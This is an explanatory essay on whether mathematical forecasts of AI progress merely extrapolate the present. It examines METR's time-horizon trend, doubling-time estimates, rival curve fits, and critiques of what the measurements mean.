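# Do mathematical forecasts of AI only project the present into the future?

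## What is a mathematical forecast of AI, and what is the objection to it?

A mathematical forecast of AI uses a formula to make predictions about future AI systems from measurements of past ones. The simplest kind extends a growth curve. More elaborate kinds use equations that describe AI helping to improve AI, or run a simulation many times to get a range of dates. Critics object that these forecasts only extend today's growth rates and today's opinions about what the measurements mean.

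The dispute extends well beyond statisticians. A chart of AI progress from the non-profit testing organisation METR circulates widely among engineers, businesspeople and journalists. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, it is usually shared with the message that AI models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### The parts of a forecast

METR's chart plots each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by timing skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs the models on the same tasks to estimate their time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extended that trend to estimate when a model would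 have a horizon of one month.

That forecast has four parts, as do most others. The first is a measurement, here the time horizon of each model, plotted against its release date. The second is a functional form, the type of curve the forecaster chooses before estimating any numbers. Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential. The third is the set of parameters, the numbers that fix one particular curve. An exponential has two, a starting level and a rate. In a revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the time horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The fourth is a step from the projected number to a claim about the world, such as "AI will be able to do a month of work".

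No formula covers that last step. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people given a month would also outdo them at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They added that new employees begin to justify their pay after about a month. In the first version, they wrote that a system with such a horizon "intuitively" seems transformative for society. In the revision, they say they cannot rule out that it could be. The doubling time stayed at about seven months, so the change was in their interpretation.

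### Exponential, superexponential and sigmoid growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays constant. If h₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal ratios take up equal height, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 10 to 20, and a curve that doubles every seven months rises by the same height every seven months. Fitting an exponential therefore requires only an ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date.

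Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the line bends upward on the same plot. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity. Money and computing power can't become infinite, so a model that predicts a singularity in either must fail before that date. Time horizon is an exception because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an AI that could complete every task an expert human can would have an infinite horizon by definition.

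A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises fast, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. The commonest one, the logistic curve, has the formula

h(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/D))

where K is the ceiling and t₀ the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half of K. Long before t₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and what remains is K × 2^((t − t₀)/D), an exponential with doubling time D. So a forecaster whose data all come from the early stretch has almost nothing to go on in estimating the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve: small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

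### From one hour to one month

In March 2025 the leading model on METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates it at 60 minutes, using a larger set of tasks. Growing from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. If growth is exponential, this takes about 7.4 times the doubling time.

The remaining input is the doubling time, for which there are several estimates. It was about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated around 135 days for 2025. In January 2026, METR re-estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The newest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is about 3.6 months.

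| Doubling time | Where the slope comes from | Wait from March 2025 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | models of 2019–2025 | 52 months | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | models since 2023, rounded | 30 months | late summer 2027 |
| 3.6 months | estimate of November 2026 | 27 months | mid-2027 |
| 2.9 months | models since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | 21 months | end of 2026 |

The arithmetic is certain in every row, and the dates differ by two and a half years only because the slopes read off recent data differ. The forecast in the last row is about to be wrong. Kinniment and colleagues put public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and reaching 167 hours by the end of the year would take more than two and a half doublings in six weeks. The forecast in the top row was too slow, since a seven-month doubling time would have brought models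 to only about 7 hours by November.

Changing the functional form also moves the date. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon passes 167 hours in spring 2028, more than a year earlier than if every doubling took 7 months.

The starting level matters much less than the doubling time, because halving it adds only one doubling to the wait, while a doubling time twice as long makes the whole wait twice as long. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for an older model, OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, a one-month horizon was about 4.8 years away. A doubling time twice as long would have added another 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would have added only 0.6 years.

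*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the date when the horizon reaches one month by 1.2 doublings, which is about five months if the horizon doubles every four months and about eight if it doubles every seven.

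But all of this concerns the slope over a given period in the past, and resampling old data cannot show what the slope will be next year. The revised paper's 80% interval for the one-month date is only about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues say that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply outside the test, which "are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

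### The two parts of the objection

Critics press the same two points, with less patience.

Critics object first that a forecast extends both the current rate of growth and its causes into the future. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Marcus made this objection to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years: "Every putative exponential is assumed to continue indefinitely."

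The forecast depends on the causes of the trend as well as its rate, but the causes are easier to overlook because a fitted line leaves them out. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025, the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold, and Kwa and colleagues thought it unclear whether there was room for many more such increases within five years. They suspected that training models to act as agents had sped up progress in 2024, perhaps as a one-time gain. They also expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining wait. They discuss these factors but don't include them in the regression, so the predicted date for a one-month horizon holds only if the causes persist or happen to offset one another.

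The objection also applies to interpretation, because a forecast carries forward what people now take the number to mean. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR compares the work to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do with little background, and says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. A one-month horizon is even harder to interpret. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) observed that most months-long tasks people do require collaboration, and called speculation about the effects of such horizons "fraught". Equal steps on the chart also may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

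In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus goes further and calls the combination of duration and accuracy an arbitrary measure. That seems too strong for a number that ranks models sensibly, but some people inside METR also worry about how others use it. The writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

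Recent evidence from ordinary work gives some support to this half of the objection. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

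Dynamics and interpretation can fail separately, but a forecaster can easily move from one to the other without marking the change. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, says that if the trend continues, models will be able to do a week of human work in 2028, a month of it in 2029 and a year of it in 2031. It adds that a model with a year-long horizon might be able to solve any task a human can in the relevant field. The dates depend on the slope of the trend, while the claim about "any task" depends on whether very large problems can be split into pieces that would each take a person a year, which can't be inferred from a doubling time.

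### How strong is the objection meant to be?

The weak version of the objection is that every forecast uses past data. This is true, but it is only a slight reason to doubt forecasts of AI, because it applies equally to tide tables and to the opinion that AI will disappoint. Someone who rejects a projection for this reason alone has no better basis for any other view of the future.

The strong version of the objection is that the mathematics is for show and adds no support beyond the trend itself. *The “AI 2027” Scenario* describes the AI 2027 forecast as crafted to look like science. A newsletter critique, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, uses the word "mathiness" for formalism that makes speculation seem credible.

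For the one-month example, the strong version of the objection is nearly right. A one-hour start and a steady seven-month doubling time already imply mid-2029, and the logarithm only saves counting the doublings. We can be no more confident in the date than we are that the doubling time will hold. The mathematics does show that the slope needs the most scrutiny, because an error in the slope shifts the date by years and an error in the starting level shifts it by months. To refute the strong version, a forecaster would need equations that do more than extend a line, such as equations that predict when the trend should bend.

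Defenders of mathematical forecasts have two replies. One is that explicit assumptions can be checked. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from a leading horizon of about five hours and a historical rate of a little under two doublings a year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Allowing for a possible speed-up, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the January forecasts much too conservative. Because the steps were on the page, anyone could see that the slope was the suspect one. (The 27 hours that METR reported in November, on its different set of tasks, is in fact close to Cotra's original median.)

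The other reply is that a guess made without mathematics also relies on the present. Marcus argues against AI 2027 from the field's record of broken promises, including driverless cars that were supposed to be everywhere by 2017, and concludes that the scenario is probably too early "by years if not decades". This argument also projects the past into the future. It may well be sound, but Marcus does not show how he gets from missed deadlines to a number of years, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has no specific step to check.

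The first reply works less well for long-range forecasts. Cotra could revisit the forecast after two months because its target was less than a year away. Forecasters can check only the early part of a projection to 2031 in the meantime, and over that part an exponential and the start of a sigmoid look the same.

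## Can past measurements show which curve to project?

Past measurements can only partly show which curve to project. METR's measurements rule out some curves, and results since March 2025 have ruled out a few more. But curves that nearly match over the past still give dates years apart for when very long horizons will arrive. Much of the difficulty comes from how METR gets each point on its chart.

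### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues at METR began by timing people on 170 tasks. Ninety-seven were problems in software, machine learning and security that take from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven were research-engineering problems of eight hours each. The other 66 were single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, and outside professionals with about five years' experience did the rest. Together they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

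METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from only the successful human runs. If one successful run takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. For 21 tasks with no usable human time, researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

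p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds two numbers for the model. One is h, the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half whatever β is. The other, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes β almost exactly 1. A model with those numbers should succeed about one time in five on tasks four times as long as its horizon. (This S-shaped curve runs over task length for a single model. It has nothing to do with the sigmoid over calendar time that some forecasters fit to the whole chart.)

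The last step is to estimate the trend by regressing log h on the release dates of the leading models. In the first version of the paper, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the families of similar tasks, then the tasks within them, then the attempts. As Fithian points out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The straight line on the chart is therefore a finding about the models rather than an assumption built into METR's method.

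### Why the slope is surer than the points

The horizon estimate for any single model is very uncertain. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. In January 2026 METR used a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The original set had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The larger set has 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of them.

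Near the top of the range, the results also depend on the statistician's choices. In a technical note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its horizon fell to 9 hours. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

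These errors affect the slope less because the models share many of them. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model gets a longer horizon. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor c adds log c to every point, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

This would explain why the doubling time barely moved in ErnestScribbler's robustness check, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias without more data from METR. If stronger people took on the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and the error grows with difficulty. That error would not cancel, so the doubling time would be wrong too.

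The period a forecaster chooses affects the doubling time much more than the timings do. On its original tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The regression cannot show what sped the trend up. All three figures are also calculated by assuming a straight line on the logarithmic plot, so a check that changes the doubling time by less than 10% does not show whether the line bends.

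A forecast also depends on which measure the forecaster plots. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human results to define a different horizon, the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the human testers. In the same experiments and over the same period, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the task length at which two falling success curves cross. As the model's curve nears the human one, the crossing point can move to longer tasks very fast.

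### Four curves through the same points

A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the shape of the trend directly. It uses a method from exam scoring, in which each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people take to do it, but also varies randomly, because two tasks that both take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

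The author then modeled the growth of ability over time in four ways and calculated when each would bring the 50% horizon to 125 years. That length comes from a forecast by the AI Futures group, which uses it as a possible threshold for an AI that can take over coding.

| Growth of ability | Parameters | Mean date for 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | 2 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
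| Power law | 3 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic (superexponential horizons) | 3 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | none |

All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by about six points at most, which is too little to prefer any of them.

Two curves can agree closely on past data and then diverge quickly. For example, a trend that bends slightly upward, as a quadratic on the logarithmic plot, might never differ from the best straight line through it by more than 0.3 doublings, or 23%, within the period of the data. That is far less than the uncertainty in the measurement of any recent model. But the gap grows with the square of time, so after a further period of the same length it is 17 times as large. The difference is then 5.1 doublings, which puts the curved trend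 about 34 times as high as the straight one.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow for anyone who doesn't know the right curve, because each is calculated as if its own curve were correct. A forecaster with no preference among the four would have to allow for anything from mid-2028 to never. The author adds that the intervals would be too narrow even if the right curve were known, since the analysis treats the human times as exact.

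A fifth curve had a finite-time singularity, with its date as one of the parameters. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the range of values the analyst thinks plausible beforehand, and then uses data to shift or narrow it. Here the data barely changed the range for the singularity date. A date taken from this kind of fit therefore mostly reflects the analyst's initial assumption, which is what critics of mathematical forecasts complain about.

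The measurements did help narrow the choice of curve, though. The power law can describe growth that is slower or faster than exponential, and the fitted curve grew at least as fast as exponential. Within that family of curves, the author found no support for a gradual slowdown.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the rival curves would probably fit those early years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly bent power law would fit the whole period best. This reply has some merit. METR wrote its very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, and in March 2025 the longer record served as a test. Kwa and colleagues found that a trend fitted only to models from 2023 onwards, on the longer tasks, doubled every 191 days. When they extended it backwards, it came close to the models of 2019 to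 2022, which a strongly bent curve would have missed.

But the reanalysis then refitted all four curves to the full record, and their scores were even closer together, within about three points. The older models also add a visible kink to the trend, which a single smooth curve of any of these shapes fits poorly. The agreement that Kwa and colleagues found has also weakened since. On the larger set of tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 196 days for the whole record.

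So the early data help us choose between curves only if the same process has driven AI progress since 2019. If the process has changed, GPT-2's performance is weak evidence of how AI will perform in 2030.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

The reanalysis treats levelling off as one of four possibilities. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the case for it. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. METR had argued that any inflection point lay far in the future, but the fitted curve placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues aimed to show that a plateau fits the record about as well as an exponential does, and that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile. They did not present their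 curve as a firm forecast.

They do not state the ceiling of their curve, but we can estimate it, since a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. METR's estimates for the models on either side of the inflection in early June were 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, in April) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, in July). The curve must therefore have passed through about 105 minutes at the inflection, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

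New models passed that ceiling almost at once. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15, already had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That proves little on its own, because the interval extends down to 1 hour 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the same month as the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to about 5.4 hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's measured horizon.

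Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which gives a reason for the plateau. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base language model and the other from training it to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

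They support this with a theorem about products of sigmoids. Let k technologies arrive one after another at equal intervals α, and let the overall capability be

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where σ is the standard logistic curve. The theorem says that f grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing at a falling rate until the last one, and then levels off. The logarithm makes the reason plain, because it turns the product into a sum. Well before its inflection, each technology adds 1 to the growth rate of log f, and well after it adds nothing. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet matured. With four of them, it starts at 4, drops to 3 after the first inflection, and so on down to zero.

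This works as an argument against naive extrapolation. A curve that looks exponential for years may be made up of separate advances that each level off, and we can't tell from the curve alone how many are left. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast therefore depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

The theorem describes METR's record less well. If the list of technologies is fixed, growth can only slow down as they mature, but METR's doubling times have been getting shorter. To produce that pattern, new advances would have to join the list faster than old ones level off, or rise more steeply than the old ones did. The theorem can then no longer be used to predict when growth will stop.

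The two-part model's forecast was also too low before the curve was due to flatten. It stays near METR's seven-month doubling trend until the summer of 2026. That trend rises from one hour in March 2025 to about 3 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours.

### Hours or log hours?

The sigmoid is appealing partly because it fits much better than METR's exponential by the measure Ge and colleagues used. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. For horizons of this size, the units must be squared minutes, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

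That measure favours the sigmoid. Suppose a curve predicts 4 hours for a new model that METR measured at 3 hours, and 1 minute for an old model that METR measured at 4 minutes. The first error counts 400 times as much as the second in squared minutes, but the second counts more than 20 times as much as the first in squared logarithms, because logarithms compare proportions and the second prediction is off by a factor of four, while the first is off by only a third. Minimising error in minutes therefore amounts to fitting the last few models and ignoring the rest.

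The sigmoid fits the early measurements poorly. With a ceiling of three and a half hours and GPT-5.1 Codex Max near the top of the curve, the horizon has to double roughly every 75 to 80 days in the early part. Traced back to GPT-4 in March 2023, the curve gives a horizon of around ten seconds, while METR's estimate was more than five minutes. This error is hard to see on a linear plot in minutes, where the two values are almost at the same point.

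Another result from Ge and colleagues shows how much the choice of error measure matters. They also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. METR's single exponential is a special case of this model, with the reasoning part set to zero, so fitting the model to minimise error in minutes could not have given a larger error than METR's. Its error was more than eight times as large because they had fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on the tasks, then scored it on error in minutes, which the fit had not minimised. Ge and colleagues themselves say that comparing these scores is not fair.

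Log hours seem the better choice here, because the uncertainty in a horizon is proportional to its length. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the interval ran from about 40% of the estimate to more than four times the estimate. An error of ten minutes is enormous for GPT-4 and trivial for Opus 4.5, and only a fit in log hours reflects that difference. The drawback is that a model from 2019 affects the slope at least as much as one from last month, so a fit to the whole record can still give a seven-month doubling time long after horizons have begun to double faster.

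### Twenty months later

Many curves fit the past measurements, so a natural test is to start them all from an early measurement and compare their projections with later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about one hour in March 2025 is a convenient starting point. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Curve from 1 hour in March 2025 | Prediction for November 2026 | Measured ÷ predicted |
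|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of Ge and colleagues | at most 3.5 hours | 8 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | 4 |
| First doubling 7 months, each later one 10% shorter | 9 hours | 3 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | 0.8 |
| Doubling every 104 days | 58 hours | 0.5 |

The four-month curve comes closest, but it relies on hindsight, because METR's estimate for recent models didn't fall to about four months until January 2026. Two of the other rows use doubling times from METR's original paper. The paper's main estimate was seven months, but it also reported 104 days for models from 2024 alone and warned that the choice of period made extrapolation unreliable. The seven-month projection came out nearly four times too low, and the 104-day projection about twice too high. So a reader in March 2025 who trusted the longer and smoother record would have done worse than one who trusted a single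 year of data.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks. METR's old set was running out of hard tasks. According to Cotra, it had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set adds tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Fithian sees no reason in principle why the relation between human time and difficulty for an AI should stay the same for longer tasks.

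A smaller change that METR made to its tasks in January 2026 suggests how large the effect could be. It cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new progress in AI.

The November figures have the same problem. The estimated horizon rises from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, a little over one doubling in nine months, which would look like a sharp slowdown. Yet Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace, the best model in February would have had a horizon of about 5 hours on the November scale. Either the new tasks are harder for their length, or the 12 hours were an overestimate, which the very wide interval allows. The slope between points from the two sets of tasks therefore means little.

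The test can still reject some curves. Suppose the change of tasks distorted the November figure by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered for the human timings. The true value would then lie between about 12 and 62 hours. That whole range is above the sigmoid, the seven-month line and the gently accelerating curve, but we could not tell doubling every four months from doubling every 104 days.

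Forecasts made during the year had mixed results. After seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra gave up the January median and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, a large change based on a single very uncertain measurement. That guess now looks too high on METR's new tasks, where 100 hours is almost two doublings away, or nearly seven months at the current rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still growth of ten times a year, but the forecast has another year to run.

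None of this settles whether growth is exponential or faster. Two different curves can both pass through 1 hour of human work in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. One doubles every 4.2 months. The other takes 5.1 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In January 2026 the first curve was at 5.2 hours and the second at 4.2, and METR's interval for the best model of the time included both, running from under 3 hours to 12. By the middle of 2029, the first curve reaches a little over two years of human work, while the second reaches infinity.

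## Do the measurements mean what the forecasts take them to mean?

Forecasters need to know both which curve to extend and what its numbers measure. Whether a time horizon supports claims such as "AI can do a month of work" or "AI is improving exponentially" depends partly on what kind of scale AI capability has and partly on how METR's hours compare with hours of ordinary work.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

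An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that one runner beat another but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense, and four hours is twice as long as two. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the zero on that scale is arbitrary.

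The kind of scale determines whether the shape of a growth curve means anything. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 1, 2 and 4 on a test. The gains get bigger, so progress seems to accelerate. If we take base-2 logarithms, the scores become 0, 1 and 2, and progress seems steady. If we instead replace each score x with −1/x, they become −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and progress seems to slow. All three versions rank the models identically, so if the scores are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, we have no reason to prefer one version over the others.

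Claims of acceleration or slowdown need an interval scale. Claims of exponential growth need a ratio scale, because adding a constant to every value removes the exponential pattern. For example, 1, 2 and 4 double at each step, but adding 10 gives 11, 12 and 14, which rise by the same amounts without doubling.

### Does AI capability have a scale?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has nothing close to an interval scale, so "exponential" and "slowing" are not well defined for it. A test score has to reflect some trait, such as skill at answering maths questions, and that trait has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at maths. Scores can rank people correctly even when these two links are loose. If one student gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better, because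 that would require both links to be almost exact.

Some measurements are proportional to the ability they are used to measure. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps a footballer, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis thinks AI benchmarks are much more like the football example.

The argument begins with two charts of AI progress. The first shows a nearly straight rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The second shows METR's time horizon on a linear axis, where it curves steeply upward. A reader might expect steady improvement from the first chart alone but explosive improvement from the second.

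The charts don't conflict, because a model's ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of its time horizon, h:

ECI ≈ a + b × log₂ h

So if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the ECI rises in a straight line. Lewis found the same relation in METR's data. The horizon doubles about once for each extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved, so when the horizon grows exponentially, the number of solved tasks rises in a nearly straight line.

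Capability may not be proportional to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined. The 719-minute figure is very uncertain, but better measurement would not remove this problem, because anything that doubles at a steady rate gains as much in its latest doubling as in all the time before.

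Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI's time horizon may come from how long tasks take people rather than from how AI improves. Each equal step in difficulty tends to multiply the time people need by some constant. An AI that advances by the same number of steps each year will then have an exponentially growing horizon. Few people would call METR's own engineers ten times as capable as outside testers, though they finished some tasks from METR's codebase about ten times as fast.

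Lewis's argument counts against the claim that AI capability grows exponentially. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the time horizon grows exponentially, because hours have a true zero and equal steps. Whether the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months doesn't depend on what capability turns out to be. The argument applies equally to the claim that AI is hitting a wall, since measuring a slowdown also requires an interval scale.

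### How the ECI gets its intervals

An ECI score looks like a reading on an interval scale, with models a certain number of points apart. Epoch AI gets those points by fitting this formula to benchmark results:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The link function σ, the standard logistic curve, turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI has only the scores and looks for the values of C, D and α that fit them best.

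Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and another scores 27%. The logistic curve puts the better model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the other 1 unit below, so they are 3 units apart. That distance depends on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, rising from 88% to 95% takes 0.95 units, almost as much as rising from 27% to 50%. If the curve were a straight line, the first rise would be less than a third as large as the second.

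We can't tell from the data which is right. According to Lewis, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did in the paper that introduced the index, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

Lewis regards the choice of link function as a fairly minor problem, since it mostly changes the fine detail. A more serious problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. People write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the slopes and difficulties depend on what the leading models can do at the time. The fitting method can distinguish better models from benchmarks with steeper slopes only by assuming that σ has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, it can recover only the order of the models.

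This matters for the apparent acceleration of 2024, which shows up in both the ECI and the time horizon. Reasoning models arrived around then, but so did many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Models moving from tests with shallower slopes to tests with steeper ones would seem to speed up even if they improved at a constant rate. METR's task set may contain a similar change in slope where its very short single-step tasks give way to longer ones.

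Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth, WeirdML, did not speed up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis admits that the evidence also fits a real acceleration. But the ECI and the time horizon may be distorted in the same way, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent measures would be.

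### What a doubling of the horizon measures

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian, with fellow statistician Drew Nguyen, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − β × f(log₂ t)

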